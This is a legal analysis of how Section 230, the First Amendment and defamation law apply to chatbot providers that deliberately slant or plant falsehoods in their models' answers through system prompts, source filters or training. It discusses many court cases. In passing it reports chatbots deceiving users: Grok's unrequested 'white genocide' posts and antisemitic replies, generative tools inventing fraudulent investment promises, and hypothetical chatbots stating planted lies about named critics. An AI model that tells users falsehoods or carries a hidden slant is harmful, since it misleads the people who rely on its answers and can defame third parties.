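A company has a slightly better argument for immunity when an employee acted alone. In *Delfino v. Agilent Technologies* (2006), a California appeals court held an employer immune after an employee sent threats over its computer system. A chatbot company could likewise argue that an engineer who edits the prompt out of spite is "another" content provider. But Agilent supplied only the connection, whereas the chatbot company's own model generates the false statement, and the company publishes it under its own name. A court is also unlikely to treat the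 engineer as an outsider if editing prompts is the engineer's job.

Subsection (c)(1) does not test for intent. A provider can be responsible for content it never meant to create, and a website can keep its immunity for a malicious post it deliberately left up. But a provider's purpose can still be evidence of material contribution. The US government sued EZ Lynk, which runs a kind of app store for car software, over programs that disable emission controls. In 2025 the federal appeals court in New York denied the company immunity because it had allegedly recruited the makers of those programs and worked with them. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* objects that every app store works with developers to make their apps compatible. That objection would not apply to a hidden instruction to state a falsehood, because no neutral service needs such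 an instruction.

### The argument for immunity

Everything a language model writes derives from text that other people produced, and a chatbot answers only when a user asks it something. Courts have protected search engines, which also turn other people's text into something new. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran a man's name together with the words "indecency with a child", which came from an unrelated case. Google's software had cut and joined the text, but a federal appeals court held Google immune. In 2019, another federal appeals court held Google immune after it had converted the false addresses of scam locksmiths into pins on a map.

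The statute gives this argument some support, because its definition of online services includes the makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A chatbot that summarizes ten articles digests content in the plain sense of the word, even if the summary doesn't match any of them word for word. Someone who objects to a claim in the summary can sue the newspaper that made the claim.

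Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds an argument from scale in the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025). A chatbot produces far more text than any company could check. If providers were liable as publishers for all of it, Purnell argues, the technology might not survive, just as social networks might not have survived liability for every post. Purnell would therefore treat providers as intermediaries by default and deny them immunity only when five conditions hold:

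- the model made up a specific factual allegation that has no source;
- the user did not ask for the allegation or suggest it;
- the provider received a notice identifying the prompt and the answer and explaining the error;
- the claimant suffered actual harm;
- the provider failed to act within a reasonable time after the notice.

The case for immunity is strong when a chatbot accurately summarizes what others have written, but much weaker when its answer contains a claim found in none of the sources. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, cites a suit against Google by the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric. The company alleges that Google's AI summaries falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it, and linked to pages that did not contain the claim. Baughman answers the argument that models only "remix" existing text with a point from the law professor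 Eugene Volokh, who notes that people also build their sentences from existing words and are still liable for libel.

Baughman also argues that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue, because no human made the accusation. This argument is not decisive by itself, since Section 230 already leaves many victims of anonymous posters without a practical remedy. But it does show how a chatbot differs from the newspaper summary, where the original author remains liable.

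Courts have also rejected immunity for companies that merely processed other people's data. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states let claims proceed because the defendant's own handling of public records had allegedly introduced the errors. In 2025 a California judge treated the personal profiles that the data broker LiveRamp had compiled from many sources as LiveRamp's own content. These two cases are hard to reconcile completely with the Google cases. A workable distinction is whether the source material already contained the harmful meaning, but *O'Kroley* fits it badly because the damaging association came from how Google joined two fragments.

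None of this helps the provider much when the insertion is deliberate. Purnell devised the five conditions for hallucinations. In the case of the named critic, they would let a provider publish a lie that its own management wrote and keep its immunity until the victim sent a notice. The argument from scale does not apply either, because a company with too many answers to check can still refrain from writing a false one into the prompt.

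### A filter that only removes

The source filter is a harder case because the provider only removes material. Choosing what to leave out is a traditional editorial function. The Ninth Circuit held in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) that Section 230 protects all decisions "to edit, to remove, or to post" content that comes entirely from third parties. If a newspaper sued xAI because Grok had ignored its articles about Musk, xAI would very probably win. A provider would also be fairly safe if its chatbot answered with a list of links or quoted the remaining sources word for word.

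But most chatbots write a new answer. Suppose the press reports that prosecutors have charged a rival of the provider's owner with fraud. Later articles report that a court acquitted the rival and that the owner had supplied the false evidence. The filter drops the later articles because they criticize the owner, and the chatbot tells users that the rival is facing trial. Nobody at the company wrote that sentence or altered the articles that passed the filter.

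A hypothetical in the Roommates.com decision resembles this case. If a user writes that someone "did not steal the artwork" and the website deletes the word "not", the website is directly involved in the libel and loses its immunity. Deleting every report of an acquittal can mislead readers just as badly. The provider could answer that it dropped whole articles and left the others unchanged, and that the outdated claim still comes from a newspaper. It could also argue that it meant to protect its owner from criticism, not to harm the rival. That might matter, since the court imagined an editor who deleted the word in order to create a libel.

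A defense under subsection (c)(2), which protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith, would probably fail. The Ninth Circuit held in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019) that the provision does not cover a company that blocks a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons, and hiding criticism of a provider's owner is not clearly a better reason. Baughman points out that (c)(2) also applies only to someone else's content, so it could protect the removal of the articles without protecting the chatbot's answer.

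Appeals courts disagree about whether selecting content can make it a company's own. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit in New York held that Section 230 protected Facebook when its algorithms suggested posts by Hamas to users. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, treated TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child as TikTok's own expression, outside Section 230. Under that reasoning, a provider could lose its immunity just for filtering content.

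Some judges doubt that the "traditional editorial functions" test still helps. In November 2026, New York's highest court dismissed suits against social media companies over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, wrote separately that the test "does little to answer" whether modern platforms' conduct qualifies, according to Goldman's *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (2026). Her remark does not bind other courts, and the case did not involve a chatbot.

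### What courts have decided about AI features

The few rulings on AI features come mostly from the federal trial court for Northern California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), that court held that X did not lose its Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate users' posts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). The ruling helps a chatbot provider that uses AI to decide which third-party pages to display, but it has little bearing on text the AI writes.

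*Forrest v. Meta* (2024) is closer. Scammers had placed Facebook advertisements in which the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest seemed to endorse fake cryptocurrency investments. Forrest alleged that Meta's tools had determined what the finished advertisements looked like. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because the extent of Meta's contribution was a disputed question of fact.

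The most important ruling so far is *Bouck v. Meta*, which Chief Judge Richard Seeborg issued on March 24, 2026. Investors had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that rewrites an advertiser's text and images with generative AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the decision, including an experiment in which a Reuters reporter asked the tool for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". Some results repeated the phrase, while others added new promises, such as "steady weekly income with our proven system".

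Meta argued that its tool was neutral and that the scammers had provided the fraud. Seeborg answered that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

On the same day, Seeborg accepted Meta's Section 230 defence in the Northern District of California's *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), where financial professionals complained that scammers had used their likenesses in similar advertisements. The decision describes their claim as one about how Meta had spread the advertisements. Because the scammers alone had chosen the false content, Seeborg treated Meta's algorithms as neutral tools. The two decisions thus draw the line between distributing a false statement and writing part of it.

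On June 11 Seeborg dismissed the Bouck investors' case under a 1998 law that bars many state-law class actions over false statements about securities. According to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), the investors had got around Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the fraudulent claims, but the same argument brought their suit within the 1998 law. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason.

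According to the blog, Bouck suggests that Section 230 does not cover new text from a generative model, as opposed to text the model copies. If so, the reasoning applies even more strongly to chatbots, because Meta's tool elaborated on a fraud that its customers had requested, whereas the user who asks about the named critic requests nothing false. But the *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), from another law firm, Katten, stresses that Seeborg assumed the investors' allegations were true and that the decision does not bind other courts.

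Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) also describes courts as increasingly reluctant to dismiss such cases early. Blavin is one of the defendants' lawyers in *California v. Meta*, the pending litigation over social media addiction. His role is a reason to read the article with some care, although the trend it describes is unwelcome to his clients.

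None of these cases was about a chatbot's own answer. On August 3, 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still called Section 230's application to such output an issue of first impression, meaning that courts had yet to rule on it. Ten days earlier, a court had refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports, but Crowell & Moring does not list that decision among the rulings on Section 230.

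One reason for the lack of rulings is that chatbot companies have often not raised the defence. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, had not raised it in a suit over a teenager's death. OpenAI did not rely on the defence in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which the company won under ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that a company that can win on other grounds has no reason to risk a bad precedent.

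OpenAI has since changed course in at least one case. In November 2025 it argued that Section 230 blocks the claims of a family whose teenage son died by suicide after using ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*. Most experts disagree with that position. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks the law does not protect a chatbot's own statements, according to Reason magazine. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that OpenAI is the publisher of what ChatGPT writes.

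### Grok's replies on X

On X, users' posts and Grok's answers appear in the same thread, and Musk's companies control both. Suppose a user posts a fake video of a bombing, another user asks Grok whether it is real, and Grok confirms that it is. Villanueva argues that a court should consider the video and the reply separately. X has its usual immunity for the video, but Grok's reply is a new statement generated by the company's system.

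A Missouri case about a human user supports this approach. A state senator reposted a message that misidentified the gunman at a Kansas City parade, adding a call to close the border. In October 2025 a federal court refused to extend Section 230 to what the senator wrote. Grok's reply under someone else's post is comparable to the senator's comment.

X can argue that Grok is a neutral tool when it only restates the question or quotes news reports. Villanueva thinks this argument becomes less convincing once Grok gives a verdict and X encourages users to rely on it. The argument would be weaker still for the "white genocide" posts of May 2025, which users had not asked for.

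Subsection (c)(1) also protects users, so someone who reposts a false answer by Grok without adding anything is probably immune, because xAI is "another information content provider" in relation to that user. xAI could then be liable for the false answer even though the users who spread it are not.

Suits over images may produce the first ruling. In January 2026 a woman in South Carolina brought a proposed class action against xAI because Grok had altered her photograph to show her in a revealing bikini and posted it publicly on X (Hendrix, 2026). In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI over sexual images that Grok had allegedly made from their photographs. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, considers that suit a possible test of Section 230. In both cases users asked for the images, so xAI can blame the users, which it could not do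 if its own management had ordered the content.

### A defence that the provider may have to take to trial

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 less useful to defendants even where it applies. In *California v. Meta*, thousands of plaintiffs allege, among other things, that Facebook and Instagram are addictive. The trial judge rejected part of Meta's Section 230 defence, and Meta appealed immediately. Defendants in US federal courts can normally appeal only after the final judgment. One exception is for immunity from suit, a right not to face a trial at all, which government officials often have.

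The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 provides only a defence to liability, as the federal appeals court in Denver had in 2016. The court reasoned that Congress has explicitly granted immunity from suit in other laws but did not do so here. Meta pointed to a clause under which "no cause of action may be brought" under conflicting state law, but the judges read it as a rule about which law prevails.

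A judge can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the outset. But a provider that loses its motion to dismiss will usually have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court reviews the decision. It needs special permission to appeal sooner. A plaintiff who suspects that the provider inserted content deliberately therefore has a better chance of seeing the company's records.

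Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the ruling destroys the law's main benefit. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects more specifically in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that Meta can afford years of litigation, but a small forum may not be able to and may start deleting lawful posts to avoid being sued. This is a serious concern for services that host other people's speech, but it carries less weight for a chatbot company defending a sentence it told its model to write.

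## Free speech protection for a provider's chosen slant

Section 230 protects a provider only if the content is somebody else's. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a company's own speech, so a provider that cannot use Section 230 may instead argue that its chatbot's answers are its own speech. This could benefit the provider greatly, because governments in the United States generally may not punish anyone for a viewpoint, and they may not punish a falsehood merely because it is false.

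The leading case on falsehood is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Congress had made that lie a crime, but the Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Four of the six justices reasoned that falsity alone does not remove protection and that the government can punish a lie only if it involves some further harm, as in fraud, perjury or defamation. The other two applied a more lenient test, but warned against laws that restrict false claims about subjects such as history and social science. Alvarez knew he was lying, so the protection covers some deliberate lies.

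A publisher has free speech protection for its chosen slant, along with a publisher's liability. A tool-maker has much less of that protection. A toaster manufacturer, for example, cannot object to a safety standard on free speech grounds.

### The argument from editorial choice

The best argument for protecting a provider's deliberate slant comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social networks could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion said that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to carry. A state may not alter that mix, she wrote, "to achieve its own conception of speech nirvana".

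1. The First Amendment protects a company's choice of what to include in, and exclude from, the speech it offers to the public, even when other people wrote the words.
2. A provider that decides which slant its chatbot should have makes a choice of this kind.
3. The chatbot's answers carry out that choice.
4. The First Amendment therefore protects the slant in the answers.

The first premise has solid support, though lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. The law professor Eric Goldman (2024), in *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet*, calls Kagan's opinion "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online". McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), finds that the Court treated only the enforcement of a platform's content guidelines as expression. Kagan's opinion, in a passage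 quoted by the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff, protects platforms conditionally, "to the extent" that they "create expressive products". But a written instruction to favour one party looks a lot like a content guideline, so a provider might be protected even under McBrien's reading.

*Moody* concerned posts by users, while a chatbot writes new text. That difference could help the provider, because the First Amendment protects a newspaper's editorials at least as strongly as its selection of readers' letters. But it helps only if the text is somebody's speech, which the other two premises must establish.

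In a separate opinion in *Moody*, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a platform whose staff decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and write an algorithm to find them. She wrote that the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. The source filter is almost the same case, because management decides to exclude articles critical of the owner and software carries out the decision.

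Barrett was less sure about a platform that leaves such decisions to AI, for example by telling a language model to remove anything hateful. If the model determines what counts as hateful, it is unclear whether a human made the expressive choice. Another contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy objected that she was discussing issues the case did not present. The objection is fair, and her opinion is not binding, but a trial judge has since relied on it in the first important ruling on chatbots.

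Her distinction suggests that protection depends on how specific the provider's instruction was. A provider that instructs its chatbot to say that the 2020 election was stolen has chosen the message, while one that only instructs it to distrust the media has not specified what the answers should say. In July 2025, xAI's prompts moved about a third of Grok's political answers to the left, against Musk's wishes, and it would be odd to call those answers xAI's chosen message.

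In reply, the provider can reasonably cite *Hurley* (1995), a case about Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade, in which the Supreme Court held that organizers do not need a "narrow, succinctly articulable message" to have free speech rights. Similarly, a newspaper owner may hire a conservative columnist without choosing the topic of each column. This comparison is imperfect because a columnist, unlike a language model, is a person with rights. Still, a provider that tests its chatbot's answers and adjusts the prompt until it likes them has a much stronger claim to free speech protection for those answers than one that writes a vague instruction and never checks the answers.

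### When nobody chose the words

The contrary position is that a chatbot's output is speech only if a person chose to express something by it. A court first supported this position in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit over a teenager's death. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in the case. It instead argued that the First Amendment bars the claims and compared its chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court has protected since 2011, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

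On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She thought the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Guided by Barrett's opinion, she asked whether the output was expressive, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage". She did let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center.

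*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that this left Character.AI's role under the First Amendment unclear, since the company was neither the listener nor, by its own account, the publisher. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

*Garcia* has had plenty of critics. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, considers the ruling a mistake in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, supported an immediate appeal. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that if the First Amendment does not cover AI output, the government will have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise argues that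 people are better off if the law treats AI output as speech than if officials can decide what it may contain. A Georgia state court also suggested in May 2025 that such output could be expressive, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*

These warnings are persuasive about government censorship, but they don't show that every answer is the provider's own expression. A law could protect readers against censorship without treating the company as the author. In *Garcia*, nobody alleged that managers at Character.AI had dictated the chatbot's messages to the boy, so the ruling leaves open what happens when management does choose the words.

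A California ruling on social media feeds is more useful here, although it did not involve a chatbot. California bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and Google argued that such feeds are their expression, with a message that is roughly "we think you will find this interesting". On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila (2026) refused to block the law in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. He answered that an algorithm determines what will interest users from their past behaviour, so the feed is "merely a mirror". Such a feed does not show that the company has an opinion about the content.

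Davila adopted an analogy that California's lawyers had used at the hearing, in which the companies decide to show users *blank* because users will find it interesting, but do not fill in the blank. When they ban nudity or hate speech, people at the company have filled it in, and Davila accepted that such decisions are expressive. He also rejected the argument that human involvement in building the algorithm is enough to make its recommendations expressive, because engineers who tell it to maximize engagement have set a goal without choosing a message.

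In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) describes the decision as a blow to platforms' free speech rights. The decision is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the outcome. Under his reasoning, a chatbot with memory that drifts toward the user's own politics would be behaving like the mirror, while management that orders a chatbot to prefer one candidate would have filled in the blank. A provider that imposes its own slant would therefore have a stronger speech claim than one that only tries to please its users.

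### The more deliberate, the stronger both cases

To claim free speech protection for a slant, a provider has to show that it chose the slant. The evidence for that is the same system prompt, change log and internal messages that a claimant would use to prove deliberate insertion. A provider that defends an answer as editorial judgment therefore admits what the claimant most needs to prove. It can avoid that admission by calling the answer a hallucination, but this weakens its claim to be the speaker.

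The law does not contradict itself here, because speakers can still be liable for what they say. Newspapers have full free speech rights and still lose libel suits. How much the provider gains from its admission depends on the content. It gains almost nothing in the case of the named critic, because the false claim of a conviction is defamatory, and proof that management knew it was false would meet even the demanding standard of actual malice. The admission helps a great deal with the undisclosed preference, since preferring a candidate is lawful and expressing that preference is among the most strongly protected kinds of speech.

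To use Section 230, the provider has to say that the content came from others, but its free speech defence is strongest if the content is its own. The Third Circuit relied on *Moody* when it denied TikTok immunity for its recommendations. Crowell & Moring describes this as a trade-off in which a company that loses Section 230 protection should at least gain First Amendment protection. The firm thinks Davila's ruling puts the trade-off in doubt, because a feature could end up with neither protection. That danger is real for automated personalization but smaller for a slant that management chose. US procedure also allows a defendant to plead inconsistent defences, though a judge may be less convinced that the content came from others if the provider also defends it as its own speech.

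Claimants have avoided the free speech defence by suing over a product's design instead of its content. On June 9, 2026, a California state judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube over harm to a young user. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, the judge distinguished *Moody* because it did not address liability for design features. This route is less promising against content that a provider deliberately inserted. The named critic is complaining about a sentence, and it would be hard to describe the harm without mentioning what the sentence says.

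### Has any provider claimed its chatbot's answers as its own?

Boies Schiller Flexner observes that AI companies now rely on the First Amendment more than on Section 230. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment in the first motion to dismiss in any of the suits over chatbot harms, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a victim of the mass shooting at Florida State University has urged a federal court to reject a free speech defence, which OpenAI apparently raised in a suit over the shooting. In these cases the company is defending answers that nobody there wanted, so it has little reason to claim them as its message.

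xAI has gone further, in a case where it was the claimant. In April 2026 it sued to block a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination". The law required developers to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not unlawfully disadvantage people by race, sex or other protected traits. It exempted uses meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that Colorado would force Grok's output to conform to the state's viewpoint, and that a state may not compel xAI to voice its messages. This treats Grok's output as xAI's own speech.

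xAI's complaint is unusually frank about how a developer can insert an opinion into a model. In its example, a developer in Oklahoma City dislikes the Denver Nuggets. After initial training on general text, the model associates Denver's Nikola Jokić with basketball at a strength of 0.6 and Oklahoma City's Shai Gilgeous-Alexander at 0.3, so it names Jokić as the best player. The developer then trains it further on selected data until Gilgeous-Alexander's figure reaches 0.9 and the model names him instead. xAI argues that the new answer expresses the developer's judgment. The complaint calls the example simplified, and real models do not store opinions so neatly.

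xAI makes the same argument about system prompts, through which a developer can tell a model to be conservative, neutral or liberal. As evidence of its own editorial judgment, it cites a line in Grok's prompt about not shying away from well-substantiated claims that are "politically incorrect". In July 2025, xAI had blamed the accidental return of a similar instruction, among others, for Grok's antisemitic posts. The two positions are compatible, since the newer line requires substantiation and a company can regret one version of an instruction while standing by another. Still, they illustrate how a provider may call its prompt an expression of its values in one dispute and a technical fault in the next.

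The complaint's broadest claim, that "every choice that xAI makes when developing Grok is an expressive act", goes too far. Some choices concern only speed or cost, and under Davila's reasoning even a choice about what the system should aim for may not be expressive. xAI seems aware that this claim could fail, because it also argues that Grok's users have a right to receive the answers whoever the speaker is, which would protect the answers without making xAI their author. For this it relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad.

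No court has ruled on these arguments. The Justice Department sought to join the case, but on equal protection grounds, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On April 27 the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case until xAI could respond to the final rules or to a replacement law. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports that Colorado has since adopted a replacement. The new law drops many of the disputed provisions, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, which may leave the court little or nothing to decide.

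The complaint could still matter in other suits. If Grok followed xAI's instructions to accuse a critic of fraud, the critic's lawyers could cite the complaint, in which xAI described Grok's output as the company's own speech. A company's statement in one lawsuit usually does not bind it in another, but the other side can normally use the statement as evidence.

### Governments that demand or forbid a slant

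The First Amendment gives a provider its clearest protection when a government tries to set the slant itself. US law has allowed this in one medium, broadcasting, where federal regulators required fair coverage of controversial issues from 1949 to 1987. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1969 because radio frequencies were scarce. It refused to extend that reasoning to newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), striking down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply to attacks in print. No similar shortage limits the number of chatbots, so a law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would probably fail.

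The federal government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires that developers not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Few legal texts come closer to a rule against deliberately inserting slant.

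The White House budget office issued the implementing rules on December 11, 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models and obtain documents from the vendor, such as its acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. The vendor does not have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system. A vendor that sold a model it knew was slanted while certifying it as neutral might also face a claim under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

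A purchasing condition differs from a regulation because a company can decline the contract and keep selling its slanted chatbot to everyone else. An agency that wants neutral summaries for its staff is choosing what to buy, much as it may commission a leaflet with a particular message. But the Supreme Court limited this power in 2013, in a case about a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may define the programme it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. On that reasoning, an agency can require neutrality in the version of Grok that it buys, but it would have a much weaker legal case for cancelling the contract over what Grok tells the public on X.

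A vendor can easily give the government its own system prompt, but training a separate model is expensive, so a purchasing condition that affects training may also change the public version. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological "dogma" and gives no conservative counterpart. That one-sidedness would probably make a regulation of private speech unconstitutional. It is easier to defend in a purchasing rule, though it would help a vendor who claimed that an agency had punished it for its politics.

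China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Under a 2024 technical standard, at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The measures make the provider responsible as a *producer* of online content, a status roughly like a publisher's but without a publisher's rights. A Chinese provider can therefore be penalized for omitting a slant that an American government could not lawfully require in chatbots for the general market.

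American users may still have a right to receive answers slanted toward a foreign government's message. xAI cites DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan as an example of a model that serves its government's message, but *Lamont*, the case xAI relies on to defend its own users' rights, concerned foreign government propaganda. A law that banned DeepSeek's answers because of their viewpoint would face the same free speech objection.

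### The false political claim and the undisclosed preference

Suppose a provider instructs its chatbot to state as fact that the 2020 election was stolen, without accusing any person or company. If the answer counts as the provider's speech, *Alvarez* makes it very hard for a government to punish. The provider knows the claim is false, but the claim defames nobody, and a vague injury to public debate is unlikely to justify punishment. Even the two concurring justices in *Alvarez*, who applied a more lenient test to the law, thought prosecuting political falsehoods was particularly risky because officials could prosecute only their opponents' lies.

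Two arguments support giving a hidden insertion less protection than an ordinary political lie, though no court has accepted either. First, the four justices in *Alvarez* expected truthful speech to correct false speech. Others can correct a politician who lies at a public meeting, but a chatbot answers one person in private, so other people may not know that the answer needs correcting. Second, the users' right to receive information is a poor basis for protecting the insertion, because that right protects willing listeners, and somebody who asks a factual question has not agreed to receive a planted falsehood. Both arguments are stronger against a provider that presents its chatbot as a reference work than against one like Gab, which advertises its ideology.

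If courts decided that the output was not speech, the provider would lose the protection of *Alvarez*, but it would still be liable only if the answer broke a law.

The undisclosed preference has even stronger protection because it involves no false statement about the candidates. In *Tornillo* the Supreme Court counted a newspaper's treatment of public officials, "whether fair or unfair", as editorial judgment. In 1966 it had struck down an Alabama law that made it a crime to publish an editorial on election day urging people to vote a certain way. It has also protected people who hand out anonymous political leaflets, so speakers do not lose their right to speak through secrecy alone. Election law can require some disclosures about spending, but a general ban on slanted answers would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

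A provider's free speech defence is weakest for its advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. If a company advertises its chatbot as neutral and then defends the chatbot's slant as its own viewpoint, it makes it easier to prove that the advertisement was false. xAI comes close to this problem by describing Grok as "unbiased and objective" while attributing its design choices to a "viewpoint-driven philosophy". It can answer that a commitment to neutrality is itself a viewpoint, but a provider that had secretly told its chatbot to favour a candidate could not give that answer.

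## Defamation by a statement the provider inserted

The First Amendment limits defamation suits, but it gives little protection to a speaker who knew that a damaging statement was false. A provider therefore takes its clearest legal risk in the United States when its management plants a lie about a named person. In the first of the two leading American rulings on chatbots and defamation, in May 2025, a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI over a falsehood that was plainly an accident. In the second, in July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a claim that Google had engineered its chatbot to defame him.

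### What the named critic has to prove

Defamation is mainly state law, within limits that the Supreme Court has set. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements under Delaware law:

- the statement is defamatory, meaning that it tends to damage a reputation;
- the defendant published it to a third party;
- it refers to the plaintiff;
- the third party would understand it as defamatory;
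- the plaintiff suffered an injury.

The statement must also be factual and false. Whether the critic has a fraud conviction is a question of fact that court records can settle. Calling the critic a bitter crank would normally be an opinion, for which nobody can sue. A false report of a conviction is plainly defamatory, and the provider's instruction identifies the critic by name.

In defamation law, a statement is published once it is communicated to at least one person other than the plaintiff. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, point out that a chatbot does not defame people who merely look themselves up, but that its answer to anyone else counts as published. A system prompt instruction to accuse a critic is therefore not yet defamation, and the critic has nothing to sue over if no user ever asks about them. If users do ask, the critic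 must still prove publication, which is harder than with a newspaper because each answer appears on one person's screen. The provider's logs could show who received the accusation, but the critic will normally see them only in discovery.

Providers have argued that they don't publish anything. In a 2023 brief in the Georgia case, OpenAI cited terms of use that describe ChatGPT as a tool for producing "draft language" and make users responsible for what they publish. This argument has some appeal when a user is drafting a press release, but it fits badly when a user asks who the critic is and gets an accusation written by the provider's management.

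A related argument is that the company took no deliberate action, because its software responded automatically to a request. Some courts have accepted this in copyright cases. In the case of the named critic, however, someone at the company decided how the chatbot would respond. Even without such a decision, Henderson and colleagues expect courts to treat a chatbot's design as the company's own act.

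States differ on what harm a plaintiff must prove. Many treat a false accusation of a serious crime as defamation *per se*, so the plaintiff does not have to prove a specific financial loss. Tennessee does not presume damages, but it accepts humiliation or emotional distress as an injury.

### How much fault, and whose

The degree of fault plaintiffs have to prove depends on who they are. A private person generally has to show only that the publisher was negligent. Public officials and public figures have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". People who join a public controversy count as public figures for statements connected with it. A well-known campaigner against AI companies would probably be one, but a customer who once posted a bad review would not.

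Even gross carelessness falls short of actual malice. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that a speaker is reckless if they had serious doubts about a statement's truth and published it anyway. Defendants rarely admit to such doubts, so plaintiffs usually rely on circumstantial evidence. Adams mentions a fabricated story, an accusation so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it, a motive to harm the plaintiff, and a refusal to acknowledge a known error. The named critic could have much stronger evidence in a written instruction to state a conviction that management knew did not exist.

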